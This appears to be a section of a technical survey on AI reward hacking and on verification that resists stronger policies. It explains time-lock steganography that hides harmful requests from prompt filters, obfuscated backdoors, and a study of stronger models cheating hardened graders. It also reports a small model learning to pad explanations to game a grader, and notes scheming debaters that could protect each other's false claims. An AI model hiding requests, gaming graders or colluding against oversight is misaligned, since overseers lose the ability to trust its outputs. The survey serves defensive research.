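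An auditor can find the flaw in this example by reading the grader's code carefully. The code rewards something other than a repair, and the auditor can remove that part without solving any puzzle. An audit that counts only exploits the auditor has carried out would miss the flaw if the auditor can't solve the puzzle.

### Flaws that a reader cannot see

Ball and colleagues show how to hide the puzzle as well. They study *prompt filters*, programs that inspect each request to a language model and block the ones that would lead to harmful output. Their setting has an untrusted model, a simple generator of innocent prompts, and a filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter's developers may query the model while training the filter but cannot see the model's weights. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

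The construction exploits the way language models write. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and uses random numbers to choose one. Someone who supplies the numbers instead of drawing them can store a message in the text. If the numbers look random, the text looks ordinary, and anyone with the same generator can work backwards from the text to the numbers. The attack has three steps:

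1. An adversarial generator makes a time-lock puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a short harmful request.
2. It puts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a form that looks like random bits, and runs the innocent generator with these bits as its random numbers. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The untrusted model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. When it finds no hidden request, it answers normally.

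Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. It states that, for any innocent generator with enough variety, there are an adversarial generator and a model that work in this way, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two generators' prompts apart. The formal version assumes the repeated-squaring puzzle and bounds the filter's advantage by an inverse power of the security parameter, which is a weaker guarantee than the negligible advantage required by most cryptographic definitions.

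Several premises also hold for environments. An auditor who is weaker than the policy takes the place of the fast filter, and cannot reject every environment. Many environments have plenty of room for random-looking content, such as data files, identifiers and hashes.

The assumption that someone built the attack deliberately applies less well to training environments. In the theorem, one party hides the request and another knows how to look for it. Ordinary designers don't plant exploits in their graders, and an ordinary policy has no procedure for decoding them. The nearest counterpart would be a model that writes environments on which it, or a close copy, will later train. Ball and colleagues have a stronger result for such cases. If the adversarial generator and the model share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the hidden requests, even one that runs longer than the model.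 This result assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

An auditor can also spend weeks on one environment before training starts, whereas a prompt filter has to keep up with users. An auditor with two days and hardware as fast as the policy's could solve the 28-hour puzzle. The theorem therefore applies best to environments that developers audit today and use later with policies that can think for longer, or faster, than any current auditor.

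Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender with much better access. A *backdoor* is a change to a function that makes it behave differently on a special input, the *trigger*, and almost nowhere else. They define security against backdoors by a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function *f* from some class of functions.
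2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* at *x*\*, but may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction η of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

If we apply the game to training environments, *f* is a grader that accepts only intended outcomes, *f*\* is a grader with a flaw, and the trigger is an attempt that exploits the flaw. The defender can see the grader's entire code and the suspicious attempt, while an auditor who works before training can see only the code.

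The random trigger keeps the game from being hopeless for the defender. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one input. If the attacker could choose *f* after seeing the trigger, it could choose an *f* that accepts the trigger and an *f*\* that accepts some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would receive a function that accepts one random input, together with an unrelated input that it rejects. The attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender could do no better than guess at random.

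When the trigger is random and computation is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. This is measured by the *VC dimension*, *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For the class whose functions each accept one input, *d* is 1, because no function accepts two. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender fails with probability *d* × η, up to a constant factor, or one half if that is smaller.

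The defender in their proof draws roughly 1/(5η) random inputs, few enough that it will probably miss the altered ones, and labels them with the function it received. It then fits a rule from the class to this sample and compares the rule's prediction at the suspicious input with the function's answer. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The method works because a rare backdoor makes a function atypical of its class, and a rule learned from a modest sample is unlikely to reproduce the backdoor.

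However, learning the rule can take exponential time. Theorem 5.5 of the paper shows that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss for *polynomial-size circuits*, a class that includes essentially every fast program with inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled.

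In the proof, *f* is a scrambled program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker makes *f*\* from a damaged copy of the key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. It then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and scrambles the result. A fast defender who reads the code and runs it on the trigger cannot tell that the answer is wrong, because the right answer looks like a coin toss. A defender with unlimited computation could extract the evidence of tampering from the code and would almost always win, because the two functions differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, where *n* is the input length in bits.

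Simpler classes can be much easier to defend. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. When inputs to a small tree are uniformly random, they seldom reach a very long branch, but a rare backdoor has to be on one. The defender can therefore flag any input that follows an unusually long branch, in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. A grader with a restricted, readable form may likewise be easier to audit than an arbitrary program.

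### The charge of contrivance

Nobody writes graders that reward solving time-lock puzzles, and programmers seldom scramble their own test files. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often turned up later in real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a weakness that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. This is one case picked for its outcome, so it does not show how often contrived weaknesses become real ones.

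Christiano and colleagues compare their game with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates during training but not afterwards. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program, though a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that in practice nobody chooses the trigger at random, and that a defender who held the original key could find the trigger easily. Both points apply to graders. A grader's flaws come from its designers' mistakes, which tend to occur in familiar places, and the designers usually know how they built the grader.

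The constructions still disprove the general rule that if a weaker searcher finds no flaw, a stronger one won't either. Anyone who relies on a weaker searcher's failed audit therefore needs a further reason specific to the environment. The constructions don't show whether naturally occurring flaws are ever this hard to find.

A large gap between auditor and policy can also arise without cryptography. Suppose an exploit requires 20 correct steps in a row, with no feedback until the end. An auditor who gets each step right half the time completes it about once in a million attempts. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. More auditors would help here, unlike with the puzzle, because a million attempts have about a 60% chance of including a success. But an audit of a few hundred attempts would almost certainly find nothing.

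### A weaker model hardens the graders

Zeng and colleagues tested how far a weaker model can protect environments against stronger ones. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to *harden* 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which means to search their graders for flaws and repair them. Then they let three stronger models attack the results. The process began by giving each grader the separate container described earlier, which received only the files that the task was supposed to produce. After this, Luna worked in rounds:

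1. Luna read the grader's source code and made up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. If an attempt succeeded, Luna changed the grader, the task's set-up or the list of copied files to block it.
3. A reviewing model checked that the change had not weakened the tests. The system then replayed known honest solutions, and a fresh model tried to solve the task honestly without seeing the grader. If any check failed, Luna revised the repair.
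4. The next round of attacks began from the repaired version.

The loop ended after 15 rounds, or earlier if Luna's attacks failed. Luna could read the source, an advantage meant to make up for its weaker skills.

The evaluation used GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three attempts per task in each condition. Some attempts were honest. In others, Zeng and colleagues instructed the model to cheat, either with no help, with descriptions of published exploits, or with the current grader's source code. An attempt counted as cheating only if it earned the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol judged that it had exploited the grader. Opus 5 was the strongest attacker:

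| Claude Opus 5, share of attempts | Original tasks | After separation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful cheating, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful cheating, published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Successful cheating, grader's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Luna's repairs clearly reduced cheating by models stronger than Luna and did little harm to honest work. When given the source, GPT-5.6-Sol cheated successfully 82.4% of the time on the original tasks and 49.3% on the hardened ones, while Gemini's rate fell from 83.3% to 40.2%. But Opus 5, also given the source, cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the hardened tasks. Luna had either run out of rounds on these tasks or stopped finding exploits.

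The array-averaging task from the previous section shows how a failed search can mislead. After five repairs, all three of the weaker model's attacks failed, so the loop stopped and labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another way to make a program look faster than it was. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe "robust" as an empirical stopping outcome and not a security guarantee.

When Luna had to work without the grader's source, Opus 5 with the source still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts after hardening, compared with 63.1% when Luna could read it. Hardening the whole set also cost much less without the source, about $56 instead of $153, which suggests that many loops ended early because Luna found nothing more to repair. If so, some of the difference in success rates comes from Luna doing less work, but a blind auditor's failure misleads precisely because it ends the search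 while flaws remain.

The attacker's access matters just as much. On 53 KernelBench tasks hardened by another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, Opus 5 without help failed in all 159 attempts. By the formula above, its average success rate was below 2% with 95% confidence. When it could read the graders, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on the same tasks. An auditor without the graders' source would have rated these tasks nearly perfect.

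Repairs can also reduce cheating by making the grader reject good work, which isn't a useful improvement. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks on Luna's repairs, Opus 5's success with the source fell further, to 57.5%, but its honest success fell to 71.2%. Even with the checks, hardening lowered Gemini's honest success from 92.5% to 84.5% on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks.

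More hardening might close more of the gap. With the source, Opus 5's success rate on Terminal Bench was 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Most of the improvement came early, and the later rounds gained about one percentage point each. But the whole process cost an estimated $1.45 per task, excluding some checks, while Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 per task on computation during training. Designers could afford a much longer search, though nobody has shown that the decline would continue.

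The most favourable figure in the study should be read with caution. Before hardening, Opus 5 had cheated without help on 295 tasks across the three collections. After hardening, all three of its attempts to cheat failed on 201 of them, or 68.1%. But three failures on a task are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. An exploit that works in 10% of attempts would fail three times in a row 73% of the time, yet it would have a 99.9% chance of working at least once in a training batch with 64 attempts at the task.

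Zeng and colleagues selected Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, which also limits the conclusion. The study therefore measures what happens after a weaker auditor has found and repaired some flaws, and leaves out tasks where that auditor finds no flaws to begin with.

Zeng and colleagues also did not train a model on the hardened tasks, and they leave this test to future work. The stronger models cheated because their instructions told them to, and they had three tries. A policy in training might never look for an exploit, so the measured rates could overstate the danger. Or it might make thousands of attempts and learn from each success, in which case the rates would understate the danger.

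### What the training run reveals

Developers can keep auditing while the policy trains, which makes the policy part of the search for flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during training, even though they had audited the environments beforehand. Some of the flaws gave away answers. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions where the policy could read them. The total is not a count of exploits, because it also includes repairs to broken tasks, such as problems with empty descriptions.

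*MiMo-V2.6* also describes using both methods. Models attacked the environments before training, and auditors then read the policy's attempts for shortcuts that the screening had missed. Attempts earned no reward if a grader model confirmed an exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training, but that figure can include only exploits that the grader recognised.

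Audits of this kind take work, but Moya and colleagues prove that an observer cannot, in general, tell from the rewards when a policy has begun to cheat. This holds even if the observer sees every task, response, and grader verdict, as well as all the model's weights and updates, and lacks only independent information about which accepted responses are correct.

Suppose that, in the median task, one team wants a function that works for every list, and another needs the right answers for only the four test lists. Both use the same grader and train the same model with the same random choices. Stored answers are an exploit for the first team but a correct solution for the second. Training never uses the teams' intentions, so the two runs produce identical records. An alarm based only on the record must therefore sound for both teams or neither, so if it detects the first team's exploit, it also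 raises a false alarm for the second.

Knowing that the run contains some exploits does not help identify them. For any accepted response, Moya and colleagues construct two possible sets of correct answers. Both fit the record and imply that the run contains exploits, but the response is correct under only one of them. Any method that labels the response from the record alone is wrong at least half the time under one of the two sets. For a similar reason, no automatic correction based only on the record is guaranteed to make exploits rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

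These results rule out guarantees based on reward curves, gradients and other statistics of the run. They do not apply to an observer who knows what the task requires, because that knowledge excludes some of the possible sets of correct answers. Someone who knows that the designers wanted a general repair can read the stored-answer function and see that it is wrong.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then added a correction to training that used accurate labels for some of the accepted answers. This raised the share of correct test answers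 to 97.2% when all accepted answers were labeled and 95.2% when a quarter were. The correction depends on auditors who can tell a correct answer from a wrong one that the grader accepts. That was easy for strings of digits, but a policy much stronger than its auditors may produce exploits that they mistake for good work.

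## Checks that hold against policies far stronger than their designers

A grader can sometimes reject a wrong answer without understanding how the policy produced it. Cryptography and complexity theory offer several checks that a modest computer can run and a far stronger opponent cannot fool. Some rest on hardness assumptions and others hold even against unlimited computation, but all leave some exploits open.

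### Secrets that a policy can only guess

The simplest protection is a random string that the policy never sees. If the string has *k* bits and all 2ᵏ possibilities are equally likely, then *q* guesses find it with probability at most

*q*/2ᵏ.

Adapting later guesses to earlier ones does not help, because a failed guess rules out only the string just tried. The bound does not depend on computing power. With a 64-bit string and one guess in each of ten million graded episodes, the probability of ever guessing correctly is about 5 in 10 trillion.

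The bound assumes that the policy learns only whether each guess was right. Feedback on part of a guess removes this protection, as it did for the six-step exploit earlier. Suppose the 64 bits are 16 characters with 16 possible values each, and the grader compares them from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. A policy that can measure how long a guess takes to fail then needs at most 256 guesses. Partial credit for matching characters would reveal just as much.

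In the median task, the designers can stop a policy from passing by ending the program early with a signal of success. They would run the tests in a separate process, which reports a pass to the grader with a secret code drawn for that episode. A submitted program that exits early can't supply the code. The tests need their own process because a program that shared memory with them could read the code. This prevents only forged reports, so a wrong function that happens to pass the tests still earns the reward.

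Drawing the test lists at random after the policy has submitted its function limits that exploit too. If the function is wrong on a fraction δ of lists, it passes *m* random tests with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. For δ = 1% and *m* = 1,000, this is about 4 in 100,000. The policy gets many tries, so designers have to multiply this probability by the number of episodes to bound the chance that any such function ever passes. Over ten million episodes, about 2,300 tests per episode keep that chance below one in a thousand. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so designers need few extra tests to guard against a policy that makes many more attempts. But a function that fails on only one list in a million passes 2,300 tests 99.8% of the time.

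### Signatures on results

With a *digital signature*, the sender signs a report with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The receiver therefore has no secret to leak, unlike with a secret code, which both sides must know. The reduction described earlier shows that a policy can forge a signature only if it can find a hash collision or break the underlying signature scheme.

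Designers could have a separate machine run the tests and sign a record of each result. The record would contain the verdict, the task, a hash of the submitted program and a random number the grader has just issued. The hash stops a policy from attaching a signed pass to a different program, and the random number stops it from reusing a pass from an earlier episode. The grader accepts only signed records, so a policy gains nothing by overwriting a results file.

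Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* explains that a signature on an identity credential shows that a trusted issuer produced it and that its contents have not changed since. The contents may still have been false when the issuer signed them. Similarly, if the machine runs the function with four stored answers on those four lists, the function passes and the machine signs a genuine pass. The machine also signs a pass if the program ends early and it mistakes this for success. So a signature prevents tampering after the verdict but does not stop the verdict from being wrong in the first place.

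The policy might also steal the private key, or trick the machine into signing a record that the policy chose. The software that checks signatures can be faulty too. *Chai* (Villa, Kim et al., 2026) describes an AI system that looks for misuse of cryptography in software libraries, partly by comparing how different libraries behave. The system found a critical, previously unknown vulnerability in a library that billions of devices use for secure connections.

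### Answers that certify themselves

For some tasks, no wrong answer can pass the check. Suppose the task is to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. The grader accepts any two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, such as 83 and 97, and any such pair is a correct answer. In the earlier file task, wrong files with the right hash exist, and the designers rely on nobody finding one. Factoring needs no such assumption, because even a policy with unlimited computation can pass only by giving a correct answer.

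The guarantee holds only if the task is stated exactly. If the grader's author forgets to exclude 1 as a factor, 1 × 8,051 earns full reward. If the factors have to be prime, the grader must also check that they are. The usual quick test, Miller-Rabin, checks a number against several randomly chosen "bases", and a composite number passes each check with probability at most ¼. Twenty random bases reduce the chance of error to at most about one in a trillion. This bound doesn't apply to a fixed list of bases, and mathematicians have constructed composite numbers that pass every check on particular lists.

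Formal proofs extend the idea to many more kinds of tasks. In a proof language such as Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the rules are consistent and the kernel is correct, no proof of a false statement will pass, whoever wrote it. Designers could ask for a repaired median function and a proof that it returns the right value for every list. This would rule out stored answers and the rare faults that random tests miss.

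A mistake in the statement would still let a wrong function pass. If the theorem covers only lists that are already in order, a function that never sorts its input can satisfy it. The grader must also check which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets authors declare new ones, and a false axiom can make anything provable.

People can also read too much into a correct theorem. The research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in November 2026 included formal versions of its main claims in Lean 4, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, cautions that a formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. The main result concerned how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows with key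 size. Users of encryption also needed to know how much computation an attack would take at the key sizes in use, which was an astronomical amount.

An answer that proves its own correctness can save a weaker checker a lot of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, including one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos recovered working signing keys for two public challenges within hours on a single server. Anyone can check such a key by signing a message with it.

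Another attack, on a weakened version of the cipher AES, requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Mythos took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A third attack, on a weakened version of the cipher LEA, was easy to check because the researchers could draw a random key and see whether the attack recovered it.

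### Proofs by questioning

Random tests miss rare faults because each test looks at only one case. For some problems, though, a single random question can expose an error anywhere in the answer. Take the multiplication of two matrices, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns. The ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977. The checker picks a random vector **r** of zeros and ones and tests whether

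A(B**r**) = C**r**,

where C is the claimed product. This takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications.

If even one entry of C is wrong, C fails the test with probability at least ½. Changing the entry of **r** that multiplies the error changes the two sides of the equation by different amounts, so at most one of the two choices for that entry can hide the error. Forty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about one in a trillion, for about 1% of the work of multiplying. The bound holds for any policy that commits to C before the checker draws **r**, but it requires exact arithmetic. Programs for graphics processors round their results, so their graders have to tolerate small differences, and a policy may find errors that fit within the tolerance.

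An *interactive proof* extends this to an exchange of questions and answers. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true, and the verifier asks random questions. The protocol's *soundness* is its guarantee that a false claim passes with at most a stated probability.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and colleagues, 1992) introduced the *sumcheck protocol*, which checks the sum of a polynomial *g* over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰, too many for the verifier to add up. All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, so only the remainder after division by *p* matters.

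1. The prover states the total.
2. The prover leaves the first variable open, sums over all the others, and sends the result, which is a polynomial *s* in one variable.
3. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the stated total. It then picks a random number *r* below *p* and sends it to the prover.
4. The prover now has to defend the claim that the sum with the first variable fixed at *r* is *s*(*r*). The two repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining variable.
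5. When every variable has a random value, the verifier computes *g* at that single point and compares it with the last claim.

If *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 2*xy* and *p* = 101, the four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the true total is 6 and the honest first polynomial is 4*X* + 1. If a dishonest prover claims 7, this polynomial would fail the check in step 3, so the prover sends a different one, such as 5*X* + 1. If the verifier then picks *r* = 10, the prover's polynomial gives 51 but the true value is 41, so the prover must defend another false claim.

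In the second round, the true polynomial is 21*Y* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The prover needs a sum of 51, so it sends 31*Y* + 10. The verifier picks 7. The prover's polynomial gives 227, which leaves a remainder of 25, but *g*(10, 7) is 157, which leaves 56. The remainders differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover escapes only if a random number falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, so the chance of escape is at most *d*/*p* in each round. Over *n* rounds, it is at most

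*nd*/*p*.

In the small example, this is 2/101, or about 2%. With 100 variables, degree 3 and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is 300/2⁶¹, or about 1.3 in 10¹⁶. The prover sends four numbers per round, enough to fix a polynomial of degree 3, so the whole exchange takes about 4 kilobytes. The verifier checks the total only up to multiples of *p*, so checking the exact value of a total as large as 2¹⁰⁰ requires a larger prime, which also makes the error smaller.

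Sumcheck can prove how many settings satisfy a list of logical conditions. The designers write *g* to equal 1 when a setting satisfies the conditions and 0 otherwise. Soon after the method appeared, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is called PSPACE, the class of problems with interactive proofs is called IP, and Shamir's theorem is IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes, for example, deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, which means 10⁵⁰ lines of play if there are ten replies to each of 50 moves. An interactive proof needs only a conversation of manageable length.

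For a training environment, this would mean an ε that does not depend on *t*. But the honest policy must in general sum over 2⁹⁹ settings to compute the prover's first polynomial, and if no intended policy can do this, none can earn the reward honestly. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives a protocol whose honest prover needs only polynomial time, for computations that divide well into parallel parts. The designers must also write the intended outcome as an exact computation, which they can do for a sum but not for a helpful answer to a customer.

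### Proofs that only weak provers cannot fake

Joe Kilian's *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992) relies on a hardness assumption to make checks very short. It starts from a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a long proof written so that a verifier can read a few random places and catch a false claim with probability at least, say, ½. Forty independent checks reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a trillion. The prover must fix the entire proof before it learns which places the verifier will read, because otherwise it could make up contents that pass the check.

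Kilian's prover commits to the proof by hashing neighbouring pieces together, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. When it later reveals a piece, it also sends the hashes needed to recompute the final hash from that piece. For a proof with 2⁴⁰ pieces and 32-byte hashes, this adds only 1,280 bytes per revealed piece.

A prover that can find collisions can defeat the scheme by preparing two contents for the same place and revealing whichever suits the question. Cryptographers therefore call the scheme an *argument* and reserve "proof" for protocols that hold against unlimited provers. In the terms used for training environments, the ε of an argument depends on *t*. This dependence may be acceptable, since finding a collision in SHA-256 by the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes.

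Removing the interaction between prover and verifier can have a similar effect. Engineers often do this by having the prover take each random number from a hash of the messages so far. The prover can then try many false polynomials in private until the hash gives a number that hides the error. In the 100-variable example, each hash gives it a chance of up to 3 in 2⁶¹, so after 10¹⁷ hashes its chance of success is at most about 13%. A verifier that draws fresh numbers itself would reject the proof at the first failed attempt.

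### Debate

Many tasks that designers care about require judgement and have no exact polynomial to check. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge only has to settle the last small disagreement.

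In their analysis of debate, Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial-time judge who sees one answer without a debate can settle questions that have a short, checkable proof. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels recognised 59.4% of the digits, and this rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels.

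The error bound for sumcheck holds against any prover. Debate relies on the strong assumption of perfect play, because the judge depends on the honest debater to find the flaw, which may take exponentially many steps in the original scheme. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent can use exponentially more.

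Suppose two debaters dispute the result of a computation with 10¹² steps. One states the result and the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. The other, who has run the same computation, says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about 40 rounds only one step remains, which the judge checks. A stronger debater has no advantage here, because extra power cannot make a wrong step correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow some steps to be human judgements, such as whether a source supports a sentence, and show that the judge needs to make only a constant number of them however long the computation is.

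This works because the honest debater can redo every step. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when it cannot. A dishonest debater may present a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the error.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these thousand statements is false. An honest debater who can't factor the number has to guess which range to challenge, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. The judge could run the quick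 test here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every assertion a probability of 99.9%, which means that one is false on average, enough to defeat the conclusion. The prover gains nothing by challenging any of these estimates unless it knows where the factor is.

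The guarantee requires *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims shift slightly. The argument about the thousand ranges is unstable because a single false assertion overturns it. The protocol can therefore fail to establish a true claim if the honest prover knows only unstable arguments for it. Training may also fail to reach the strategies the theorem describes. Two copies of a scheming model might protect each other's false claims if they prioritized a later goal over winning.

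### Gaps outside the protocol

A protocol's error bound does not cover mistakes in its implementation. The sumcheck bound depends on random numbers that the prover cannot predict. Suppose the dishonest prover in the small example knew in advance that the verifier would pick 10. It could send 89*X* + 60. The values at 0 and 1 are 60 and 149, which add up to 209 and leave a remainder of 7, matching its false total. At 10, the polynomial gives 950, which leaves 41, the true value. The prover can then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier will accept 7 as the total. A predictable random number generator is therefore enough to defeat a protocol that would otherwise be secure against unlimited computation.

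Even a flawless implementation checks only the statement that the designers wrote. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block actions by AI agents. Each program considers ten features of a situation, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can determine exactly which features mattered to a decision. The model was supposed to cite those features and no others.

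One of their graders instead rewarded explanations to the extent that the cited features were *sufficient* to fix the decision. The grader is an exactly defined program, and the model could not make it miscalculate. But adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features where three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true score had risen to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs that trained on it directly. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten later experiments, though by varying amounts. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, but the exploit took little skill.

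A proof that the grader ran correctly would have certified every padded explanation. Another version of the grader was missing one important rule, which made it wrong in about 10% of all situations. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that no audit can detect this without the complete set of rules.

A finished answer can also be bad in a way that no efficient checker can recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any language model there is a similarly fast one whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's answers. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, so a stronger checker is not always enough. However, they construct the standard of harm for the proof, so the result does not show that ordinary harms are this hard to recognise. In the other protocols in this section, the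 checker can either verify the answer directly or test evidence supplied with it.

### When hardness estimates fail

Signatures and Kilian's arguments also need their hardness assumptions to hold at the sizes designers choose. In 1977, the inventors of RSA encryption offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit product of two secret primes, later called RSA-129. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, some 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in eight months with about 1,600 computers. The estimate was wrong partly because computers had become faster and partly because it assumed the factoring methods of 1977, which mathematicians had since greatly improved.

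Rivest published a time-lock puzzle called LCS35 in 1999 and intended it to take 35 years. Solving it required about 80 trillion squarings, one after another, and his estimate allowed for faster chips. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years, at roughly 700,000 squarings a second. A second team with specialised hardware was close to finishing the same work in two months. Rivest underestimated how fast the squarings could be done, but his assumption that they have to happen in sequence held, since nobody found a shortcut.

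Improvements can also come after a long pause. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) describes how Peter Shor showed in the mid-1990s that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Almost 30 years later, Oded Regev found a variant that needs fewer quantum operations than Shor's algorithm when the numbers are large. Other systems fail suddenly. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant encryption, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

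AI models now contribute to this search. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos found a symmetry in its underlying *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Anthropic estimated that recovering a key of the smallest size would take 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. Finding the symmetry took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's process on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. But HAWK was never in use, and the faster AES attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

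In the same month, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five models on 191 attacks and related tasks. The models solved most of the tasks with known practical breaks. An efficient attack on a scheme called AIMer appeared after the models' training data ended, and none of them could reproduce it. This suggests that the models relied partly on attacks in their training data.

The lattice results of November 2026 went further, because they concerned NIST standards. ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, depend on problems about structured lattices, whose regularity makes keys smaller and computation faster. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. When the problems are scaled up in certain ways, the algorithm's running time is *quasi-polynomial*, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. At the sizes in use,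 however, the algorithm is much slower than known attacks. According to the preliminary assessment that Root.cz cites, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards.

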